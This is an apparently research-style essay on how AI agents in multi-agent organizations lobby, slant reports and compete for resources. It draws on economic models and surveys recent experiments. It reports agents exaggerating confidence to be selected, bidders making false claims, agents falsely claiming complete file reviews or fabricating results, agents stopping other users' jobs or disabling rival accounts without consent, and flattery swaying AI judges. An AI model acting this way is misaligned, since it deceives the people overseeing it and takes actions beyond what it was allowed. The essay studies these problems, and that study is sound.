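Suppose a testing unit's developer rewards it for the number of software faults it finds, and headquarters has to divide machines between testing and serving customers. More machines would let the unit find more faults, so it gains from any report that makes testing look urgent. It could list every fault that extra machines had caught without mentioning that most were trivial. The list would be accurate, but headquarters would have to guess how much the unit had omitted.

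Developers can limit this by combining local and shared rewards, as is usual in the larger systems covered by Zhang (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Suppose the local measure makes up 10 percent of a unit's reward, and each part of the reward falls with the square of the distance between the decision made and the decision that part favours. The unit's preferred decision is then a tenth of the way from the organization's best decision to the one the local measure favours. In Powell's model, where the cost of lobbying grows with the square of disagreement, the mixed reward causes 1 percent of the lobbying cost that a purely local reward would.

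However, the other 90 percent of the reward depends on the noisy team result, which makes it harder for the unit to learn its own job. Designers have to choose between faster learning and closer agreement. They can learn little about this choice from the systems in Zhang's survey, whose designers set the weights by hand. Zhang found no method that adjusts the weights automatically during training.

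Another remedy is to use the local measure early in training and then remove it. To teach the agent that coordinates Kimi's sub-agents to divide work among them, Moonshot gave it an extra reward for working in parallel. Because an agent can earn such a reward by launching sub-agents that do nothing useful, Moonshot added another for sub-agents that finished their work. It gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero during training, so that only the result of the task counted. This makes sense when the local measure is needed only to help the agent learn. It doesn't help if a firm later gives the trained unit a sales target.

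### Training on accepted proposals

Firms might also train units on records of which proposals headquarters approved, because approval is quick to observe, while a project's results may take months. A unit need not start out seeking approval, because training strengthens whatever behavior wins it.

In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser with a similar bias. The adviser agrees with the decision maker about how much each project is worth, but places no value on what the decision maker could do instead of any of them. Che and colleagues find that such an adviser may recommend a project that looks better even when another would be better for both.

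For example, a unit can propose a repair worth $50,000 or a redesign that is equally likely to be worth $10,000 or $100,000. Only the unit knows the redesign's true value. Headquarters could use the same machines elsewhere to earn $52,000, so it will never approve the repair. The unit's reward is the value of whatever project headquarters approves. It therefore always proposes the redesign, since even a $10,000 redesign earns it more than a rejected repair. Headquarters approves because the redesign is worth $55,000 on average. With honest advice, it would choose the redesign only when it was worth $100,000 and otherwise use the machines elsewhere, for an average of $76,000.

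A unit that earned the same reward for any approved proposal would have even less reason to care about a project's value, and might learn to tailor its proposals to the reviewer. Zhang reports that when a language model judges messages, agents may write longer ones to earn more credit. A judge from the same model family can also drift along with the agents until its approval conveys little information.

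To remove the bias, headquarters could reward the unit for whatever the machines earn, wherever they are used. The unit in the example would then get credit for $52,000 when it advised against its own project. But headquarters rarely learns what a rejected project would have earned, so it can't easily tell whether good advice or excessive caution led to the rejection. It could approve a few doubtful projects at random to find out, though some would fail.

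Experts' desire to see their advice accepted can also be useful. *Motives and implementation* finds that when experts care only about making the best public decision, every procedure for consulting them has a possible equilibrium that fails to produce that decision. When they also want their own recommendations accepted, there is a procedure whose only equilibrium produces it. Headquarters would have to design its procedure around this motive, though, and an ordinary approval process may not have the same effect.

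### Units that serve different people

An agent may argue for more resources because it is serving its user well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that act for different users of a shared resource. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce, but share a budget of 100 million. If headquarters divided that budget, each agent could serve its user by making the user's jobs sound more urgent. Headquarters might then receive four urgent requests and have no good way to rank them.

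Better training can't remove this disagreement, because the researchers want different things. A firm could instruct its agents to put the firm's priorities first, but researchers who knew this might tell their agents less or exaggerate to them, so the exaggeration would start with the researchers instead of the agents.

The firm could instead have one agent serve all the researchers. That agent would see every request and have no favourite, though each researcher would have reason to lobby it. Fixed token allowances would end most of the argument, as separate budgets do at universities, but some tokens would stay with people who had little use for them.

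### Same goal, different beliefs

Units can also disagree when they all want the same outcome. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser and a decision maker who have identical preferences but start with different beliefs, and who each know what the other believes. The adviser can investigate, then show or withhold any evidence it turns up, but can't forge evidence. If the adviser stays silent, the decision maker can't tell whether the adviser found nothing or is hiding something.

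Suppose headquarters and a forecasting unit both want to order exactly as many racks of servers as the firm will need. Headquarters expects to need 100 and the unit expects 120. Each would give half the weight to a new study of demand and half to its own forecast.

If the study points to 80 racks, headquarters would order 90 after seeing it, while the unit would think 100 was right. If headquarters orders 100 when it sees no study, the unit can get the order it wants by hiding the study. If the study points to 50, headquarters would order 75 and the unit would prefer 85. The unit then shows the study, because in its view an order of 75 is 10 racks too low, while an order of 100 is 15 too high.

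Headquarters can foresee this, so it treats silence as a mild sign of low demand. If each forecast and the study have a typical error of 10 racks, and the unit's investigation succeeds half the time, headquarters orders about 98 racks after silence, according to Che and Kartik's formulas. The unit hides any study that points to between about 56 and 96 racks. Headquarters expects 39 percent of studies to fall in this range, but the unit, which expects higher demand, thinks only about 5 percent will.

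The unit withholds evidence because it thinks headquarters would draw the wrong conclusion, not because it wants a larger budget or an easier job. This is at most a borderline case of influence activity, but headquarters loses information just as it would if the unit were lobbying out of self-interest.

More precise evidence reduces this kind of disagreement. The two sides differ by 20 racks before the study and by 10 after seeing it, because the study gets half the weight. If it were precise enough to get 90 percent of the weight, they would differ by only 2. But when units have different goals, better evidence leaves the disagreement unchanged. In that case, raising the weight on the evidence from 0.5 to 0.9 increases effort by 80 percent in Powell's formula. When the disagreement comes entirely from beliefs, it shrinks as the weight rises, and the same change reduces effort by 64 percent.

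Differing beliefs also encourage research. A unit that thinks headquarters is mistaken expects new evidence to prove headquarters wrong, so it has more reason to look for it. In the racks example, if headquarters were certain to see the result, a study would be worth seven times as much to the unit that disagrees as to one that shared headquarters' forecast. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly, because a slight difference leads to very little withholding. Headquarters gets this benefit only if it keeps the decision, since a unit that could place the order itself would have nobody to persuade.

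An adviser who shares headquarters' beliefs but not its preferences has just as much reason to withhold evidence as one who shares its preferences but not its beliefs, and lacks the latter's extra reason to look for evidence. A headquarters that wants some disagreement among its units should therefore prefer units that share its goal but doubt its forecasts.

Copies of one model that disagree only because they have read different documents can usually resolve the disagreement by sharing the documents, and units with a common goal would want to share them. Che and Kartik's problem arises only when a disagreement remains after the sharing. This might happen when models were trained differently, or when a unit has read so much that it can pass on only a summary. If a unit hides a study, headquarters might still find it by searching the unit's records, but a slanted summary would be harder to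 detect.

### Seeing a problem from one department

Dividing up the work may itself give people different beliefs. In 1958, Dearborn and Simon published a study of 23 managers who read a detailed case about a steel company and named the problem a new president should deal with first. According to Decide and Conquer's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, 83 percent of the sales executives (five of six) named sales, compared with 29 percent of the others (five of 17). If their departments made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of sales would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time.

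The managers had nothing obvious to gain from their answers, so the result suggests that people can give a department's view without meaning to lobby for it. Such a view could also lead someone to withhold information deliberately. A manager who sincerely thinks sales are the main problem may keep quiet about bad news on production because he or she expects the president to overreact to it.

Later research is more mixed. *Selectivity and selective perception* looked at managers' entire work histories and did not find the narrow thinking that earlier work had suggested. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that experience in a particular department had no effect on which changes top executives noticed in their organizations' environments. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception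 of managers revisited*, repeated the earlier studies and attributed their conflicting conclusions to differences in procedure. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. Dearborn and Simon had asked for only the most important problem, which may have made the managers look narrower than they were.

Separate contexts might have a similar effect on AI agents. An agent that has read months of sales reports and been instructed to raise sales has more information for diagnosing a sales problem than a production problem. It has no loyalty to colleagues or years of habit, so if copies of the same model notice different problems, the obvious explanation is their different contexts.

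Headquarters would also have remedies it couldn't use with people. It could show the same case to a fresh copy with no departmental history, or swap the contexts of two units and see whether their answers change. Asking for several problems instead of one would take even less effort. But giving every unit the same context could cause other trouble. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of agents with identical inputs divided jobs poorly between two services, and did better when each agent had a different random number.

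### Small disagreements and widely used evidence

Developers may not need perfect agreement, because lobbying should become too small to matter if they can make disagreement small. Powell's model supports this for a single decision. In the model, a unit with a disagreement of 0.1, a weight of 1 on the decision and evidence that gets half the weight puts in effort of 0.05, at a cost of 0.00125.

The cost can grow quickly if the same evidence guides many decisions. Powell's model has only two decisions, so the table extends it to more, as an illustration rather than an estimate for a real firm. The table assumes that headquarters makes all the decisions and that the unit cares equally about each. The evidence is worth 0.5 per decision, as in the earlier example of closing the door to lobbyists.

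| Decisions using the same evidence | Unit's effort | Cost of lobbying | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 400 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1,250 | 500 |

With 100 decisions, tilting the evidence once affects all of them, so the unit puts in 100 times as much effort as it would for one. Because the cost is half the square of the effort, it rises 10,000-fold, while the value of the evidence rises only 100-fold. At 400 decisions, the cost of lobbying equals the full value of the evidence, and headquarters would do just as well to ignore it.

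An AI organization might easily use evidence this widely. It could use one benchmark score to decide which units to give machines, which to copy and which to retire. Gathering separate evidence for each decision would remove most of the incentive to tilt the evidence. If tilting each piece had its own cost, using 100 separate pieces would cut the total lobbying cost from 12.5 to 0.125. But the organization would have to pay for 100 evaluations, which could easily cost more than the lobbying they prevented.

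The table probably exaggerates the problem for units with narrow interests. A unit that cared about only 10 of the 100 decisions would put in effort of 0.5, at a cost of 0.125. Better training also helps a great deal. In this model, reducing disagreement tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, would raise the break-even point a hundredfold, from 400 decisions to 40,000.

Small disagreements matter more when headquarters has to rely on reports it can't check. In Powell's model, the same reduction in disagreement, from 0.1 to 0.01, lowers the cost of lobbying to a hundredth, but in Crawford and Sobel's model it lowers headquarters' average squared error only to about a tenth. Developers who can't eliminate disagreement entirely would therefore still gain from making units' reports easier to verify.

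## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

A team of AI agents can do badly without any internal politics, so a result counts as evidence of influence activity only if it passes three tests:

- Someone has discretion over money, machines, work or approval.
- A unit gains if the decision goes its way, by whatever measure its training or instructions lead it to pursue.
- The unit spends effort or shades its reports to sway the decision.

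Most experiments on AI teams had other aims, and many of the failures they found pass only one or two of these tests.

### When nobody looks after a shared goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy was a project manager that divided up the job, and the other eight each wrote one part of the program. In one task, the program had to read hospital records and decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so each had to give up some safety or some savings.

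In a second task, the program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain almost no misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' average results fell below a single agent's. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
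|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

The test set included 28 patients with sepsis, so a 59-point drop means missing 16 or 17 more of them. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so something else that makes agents careful may explain part of the result. In the news task, the same behaviours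 consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

This is neglect rather than lobbying, because although the manager had some discretion over who did what, no coder gained from its decisions or tried to change them. The coders' narrow assignments acted a little like local objectives, since agents tended to treat the patients' safety as someone else's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several remedies that human organizations use. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, though it worked unevenly on two of the models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised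 the gain to 32 points and worked more reliably.

Central authority therefore helped when the problem was neglect. If the coders had also had their own goals, a safety lead who could overrule any of them would have been an obvious target for lobbying.

### When every user has an agent

The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues do involve competing interests. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compare a single agent serving all users to a team with one agent per user, whose agents could message each other. The table gives results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

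| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing machines before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

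Each agent in a team gained if its own user got more of the shared resource. Nobody was in charge, so the agents had no one to lobby, and their problems came from neglect and rivalry. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer booking instructions raised their success rate to 95 percent, well above the single agent's.

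The rivalry was most visible in the computing budget. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a related experiment in which three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions and without being told about each other. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began disabling rival accounts. Here too the agents competed without a decision maker, and an agent that can lock out a rival doesn't need to persuade a boss.

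Agents may also withhold help when they lose nothing by giving it. The experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also had no headquarters to influence. Its agents needed information from each other to finish tasks worth $10,000 each. Most models did not cooperate perfectly even when explicitly told to answer requests. When the researchers paid $1,000 for each piece of information an agent shared, some agents began sending information that nobody had requested.

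Paliskara and colleagues came closer to the conditions for lobbying by adding a team lead to the computing-budget setting. The lead had no jobs of its own, and in some versions only the lead could start, stop or resize the other agents' jobs. It therefore had discretion over a scarce resource, and the agents that could message it all stood to gain from its decisions.

Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size. With four or eight users, teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value even did better than the single agent. Any lobbying evidently didn't cancel the benefits of having a lead. But these scores measure finished work, so they don't show whether nobody lobbied the lead or the lead saw through the lobbying.

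A lead was much less useful for group orders. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45 percent succeeded unchanged, 47 percent succeeded when only a lead could place the order, and 73 percent succeeded when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs in this setting, according to a Claude model that judged the transcripts. Some of these claims may have been attempts to persuade, but the researchers didn't establish that they caused the poor results.

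### Exaggerating to be chosen

The experiment in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) comes closer to influence activity. Six agents each found material in answer to a web query and reported, on a scale from 0 to 1, how confident they were that it was relevant. A coordinator could use the work of only two agents, and it chose the two that reported the highest confidence.

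The researchers recorded each agent's confidence, then asked for it again under different payoffs, with the same material and evidence. Because only the agent's stake changed, this is a good comparison of agents with and without a local objective. The last column covers agents that could pass the selection cutoff by exaggerating.

| What the agent gains from | Average change in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
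|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral request) | 0 | 0% |
| Being chosen | +0.22 | 95.8% |
| Being chosen and being accurate | +0.07 | 51.6% |

The agents clearly gained from the decision and slanted their reports. The case only partly meets the discretion test, because the coordinator followed a fixed rule. But the rule relied on unchecked claims, so it encouraged exaggeration, as Ai2's priority labels did. A fixed rule gives little protection if units can report whatever number it requires.

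Paying for accuracy reduced the exaggeration but couldn't remove it. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small exaggeration costs very little, while being chosen is all or nothing. If being chosen is worth *B*, the accuracy payment has weight *w*, and an agent needs to exaggerate by *d* to be chosen, exaggerating pays when

*B* > *w* · *d*².

With a weight of 1, an agent that believes 0.6 and reports 0.7 expects to lose only 0.01. It will overstate its belief if a place is worth more than that.

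The researchers then removed the agent's stake in being chosen by subtracting its value from the payoff, and kept the payment for accuracy. In this test, the agents could use a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. With the accuracy payment alone, 75 percent crossed the cutoff, compared with only 2 percent after the subtraction. A version that also charged agents for displacing better candidates reduced this to 0.8 percent, though it reproduced the honest selection slightly less often.

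Employers could in principle do the same for people by paying more to whoever gets the dull assignment. Milgrom argues that they usually don't because this makes workers' incomes uneven. Varying an AI unit's reward need not have that drawback, so designers may be able to use this remedy.

However, they would have to know quite precisely what each unit gains. In a simulation where a program chose the most profitable reports, the researchers misjudged the gain by 5 percent. The simple subtraction then reproduced the honest selection only about 15 percent of the time, compared with 46.5 percent for the version with the extra charge.

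Zhou and colleagues also simulated how exaggeration damages decisions. Six specialist agents diagnosed database faults, and the coordinator passed on two of their diagnoses. When a program exaggerated each specialist's confidence to get its diagnosis chosen, the selection succeeded in 50 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent when the reports were honest. The models didn't choose the exaggerated reports themselves, so this is an estimate of the harm skilled exaggeration could do.

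### Competing for a client's approval

In *Evolving Deception* by Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. The client, a GPT-4o model, read their proposals and had real discretion over which to choose. Each bidder knew only its own abilities, costs and timetable, and its sole goal was to be selected. The six models that bid all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

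When the instructions didn't mention deception, 84 to 94 percent of single proposals contained at least one false claim, depending on the model. These bids won 2 to 10 percent of the time. After the agents reviewed an earlier contest and revised their own instructions, they won 20 to 48 percent of the time, and a larger share of what they wrote was deceptive.

This passes all three tests, though the bidders resemble competing suppliers more than divisions of one firm. A headquarters that asked its units to bid for projects would create a similar contest. The bidders' abilities hadn't changed, so some of the extra wins probably went to worse contractors, but the win rates alone don't show how much the client lost.

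Rivalry between the bidders didn't keep them honest. In another version, they could question each other's statements over several rounds, but 80 to 92 percent of sessions still contained a false claim. This doesn't contradict Vaccari's argument for opposing advisers, which requires both advisers to know the facts, because each bidder here had to guess what its rival could do.

Encouraging honesty during the review also had mixed results. It reduced the share of statements containing falsehoods to about 40 percent, but Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than without guidance. GPT-4o also counted the false claims, although the researchers found that it largely agreed with human judges.

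Training can have a similar effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The result supports the concern that training units on accepted proposals would teach them to please whoever approves the proposals, although the audiences in the study weren't managers.

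### Advisers with a known bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested Crawford and Sobel's model of reports that nobody can check. The researchers gave a language model a number between 0 and 1, and it sent a message about the number to a receiver whose goal was to learn it exactly. The language model's instructions said it would do best if the receiver chose a number a fixed amount above the true one. That amount is the disagreement between them. The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight language models.

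The models reported the number exactly when there was no disagreement, and usually reported the true number plus the disagreement when there was some. A receiver that knew about the disagreement could subtract it to recover the true number. In theory the sender would expect this and exaggerate more, but the models didn't.

The table shows how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It leaves out one model that often didn't follow the required format.

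| Disagreement | What the models revealed | The most that theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Telling the models to maximize their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. They slanted their reports whenever their goals differed from the receiver's, but this did little harm. Such slanting would do more harm if headquarters didn't know each unit's bias.

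AI units may not always be this transparent. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned what each model's messages usually meant, so being vague wouldn't have helped the models. They also got no feedback and had no chance to improve their approach, unlike the bidders in the study by Ying and colleagues. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allows, the four with reasoning abilities stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of messages, so they were able to be strategically vague but weren't without that hint.

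### Overstating finished work

An agent that reports to headquarters may claim to have done more than it has. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking 12 models to review sets of files. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

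Agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80 percent of the incomplete runs. About two thirds of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

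In a separate experiment with six models, requiring an agent to use subagents made complete reviews more common. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose under the requirement.

These results don't establish that the agents sought private gain, since they weren't competing for a budget or a better role. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the agents for looking finished. If so, an overstated report would be a learned attempt to win approval. But an agent may also overstate its report because it has lost track of what it has read.

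Other studies found both apparent concealment and apparent mistakes. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), one agent failed to download a file, made up its contents and reported success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user that every result would now appear. This was false because another part of the program still requested 100, but the agent may not have checked.

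Both kinds of report lead headquarters to make worse decisions, but the remedies differ. A better checklist may help an agent that loses track, while an agent that seeks approval needs a different reward. OpenAI reported that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced its false claims. In the Smyth experiment, three later OpenAI models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews.

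### Decision makers that respond to flattery

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of solutions to mathematics problems, adding flattery, appeals to authority and other persuasive language to the solutions. All 14 were susceptible and often gave wrong answers higher scores as a result. Appeals to consistency worked particularly well, and combining techniques increased the effect.

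The study shows that AI units might gain by flattering the judge, even on questions with a correct answer. The researchers wrote the flattery themselves, so the study isn't evidence that units would flatter without prompting, but a unit trained against such a judge could learn to do so by trial and error.

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) had nine models check a fictional company's accounts. Human auditors tend to yield to instructions from superiors and pressure from clients, and career and financial incentives move them towards the client's position. The models followed neither pattern, so findings about how people lobby other people may not carry over to people who lobby an AI headquarters.

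### A direct test

The experiment in *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) most closely resembles a firm with influence costs. Two AI traders work for ten rounds and report their positions to an AI manager, which never sees what they did. In one version, a fixed rule adjusts their budgets according to their true results, so a false report gains them nothing. In the other, the manager uses their reports to divide a fixed budget at its discretion. The researchers also record when a trader withholds information that would have raised the firm's value.

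The second version replaces the rule with the manager's discretion, which gives the traders a reason to try to influence the manager. But it also replaces true results with reports, so either change could explain an increase in false reports. The agents studied by Zhou and colleagues exaggerated under a fixed rule, so discretion isn't always necessary for exaggeration.

Experiments with allocation rules support the same conclusion. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences under several rules for matching them with partners. They mostly told the truth when the rule made lying useless, but some gained by lying when it didn't. Under one complicated rule, lying often left the agents worse off. A good rule can thus remove the reason to misreport, but it leaves less room for discretion.

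No experiment seems to have measured the full influence costs of an AI organization, including what it loses through rules that prevent lobbying. A direct test could have an AI headquarters divide a computing budget among units with different projects. The researchers would know what each project was worth, but headquarters would have to rely on the units' reports.

The researchers would randomly give the units a shared goal, purely local objectives or a mixture. One way to create a mild conflict comes from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which two drones report to a coordinator and must put the team's score first and their own second. The researchers would also vary whether headquarters uses its discretion, applies a fixed rule to the units' reports, applies a fixed rule to verified results, or gives every unit an equal share.

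Suppose the best division of the budget would produce work worth $100,000 after computing costs. When headquarters has discretion over the division, units with a shared goal produce $90,000, because communication is imperfect, and units with local objectives produce $70,000. With equal shares, the units with local objectives produce $75,000. Headquarters would therefore choose equal shares for them, and the organization would lose $15,000 compared with the shared-goal team, even though nobody was lobbying any more.

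Some of that loss might come from neglect or sabotage rather than lobbying. To check, the researchers could let headquarters see the true value of every project in some runs where units have local objectives. If the loss remained, lobbying couldn't be the main cause. They could also measure the computing time that units spend making their case, and subtract the time that units with a shared goal spend on useful reports.

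The units would need many rounds of training or feedback, because they might report honestly at first but stop once exaggeration was rewarded. Researchers could also borrow from the civil-service experiment by giving each unit two possible evaluators and telling only some units which one will decide.
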